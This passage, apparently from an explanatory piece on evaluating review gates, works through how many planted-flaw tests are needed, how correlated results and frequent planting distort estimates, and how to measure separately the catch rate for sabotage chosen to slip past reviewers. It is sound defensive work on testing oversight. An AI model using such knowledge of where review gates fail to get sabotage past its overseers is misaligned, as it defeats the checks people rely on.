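| 400 | 120 | 26% to 35% |

About 100 tests are enough to tell a weak gate from a good one. Comparing two procedures takes more, about 160 tests of each for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 45%.

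These numbers are calculated as if the tests were independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that software failures often cluster because similar inputs trigger the same fault. Review results can cluster too, if the planted flaws resemble each other or a few people do most of the reviewing. If ten reviewers each see ten flaws, and the correlation between any one reviewer's results is 0.1, the 100 tests provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. Using many kinds of flaw and many reviewers is therefore better than repeating a few convenient cases.

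Claims of very high reliability need long runs of perfect results. Reviewers would have to catch 29 planted flaws in a row before the organisation could say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90%. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a system would have to run about 4,600 times without a failure to give 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. Few human gates could come near that, and hardly any organisation could run the test.

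Frequent tests also make flaws more common, which makes reviewers more alert than usual. A team that reviews 500 changes a month could finish 100 tests in four months by planting a flaw in one change out of 20, but the results would describe reviewers who see flaws often. At one in 200, the same tests would take more than three years. A large organisation reviews enough changes to use the lower rate. A small one could test at two rates and see whether reviewers catch a smaller share of flaws when flaws are rarer, though it could only be sure of a large difference.

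Tests that copy past mistakes estimate the catch rate for honest mistakes. To estimate the rate for sabotage, the organisation can ask colleagues who know the reviewers' habits to choose flaws they expect the reviewers to miss. It can then report those results separately. Even a small set may be informative. If reviewers caught 3 of 30 such flaws, the 95% interval would be about 3% to 26%, enough to show that an overall catch rate of 30% overstated how often they catch sabotage.
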